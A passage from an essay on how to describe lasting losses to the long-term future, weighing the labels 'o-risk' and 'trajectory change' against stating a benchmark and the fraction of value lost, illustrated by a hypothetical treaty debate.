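The opponent could say that the treaty creates an o-risk. Listeners who know the term will understand that life would be tolerable but we would miss something much better. They won't learn how much we would lose, or whether the opponent is comparing the treaty with the best feasible future or with what would probably happen otherwise. Listeners who use the partial-loss version may think any lasting harm qualifies.

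"The treaty would be a trajectory change for the worse" is better in that it makes clear the treaty would cause a lasting loss. It also works for changes of any size, so nobody has to decide whether a 5% loss is large enough to count. But a listener can't tell whether the opponent expects a slight loss or something as bad as extinction.

The opponent could instead give the benchmark and the fraction lost, for example, that the treaty would reduce the value we now expect by a fifth and leave us 60% short of the best feasible future. This takes longer to say, and because the numbers are guesses, they can make a vague worry look more precise than it is. The opponent should probably give a range, or say something like "perhaps a fifth, mostly because so many people would never exist". But a critic can then see exactly what to dispute. One critic might think that the people who would never exist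 are no loss. Another might expect a future worth only 30 without the treaty, perhaps because of wars over other star systems, and conclude that the treaty would be a large improvement.

With the label alone, those two critics might both deny that the treaty creates an o-risk without noticing that they dispute different things. So in an argument about what to do, stating the benchmark and the fraction is worth the extra words. "Trajectory change" is useful when the question is whether an effect will last and its size is still unknown. "O-risk" could serve as shorthand once someone has defined it, or as a heading in a list that already includes x-risks and s-risks. But a newcomer would understand "disappointing futures" without looking it up.
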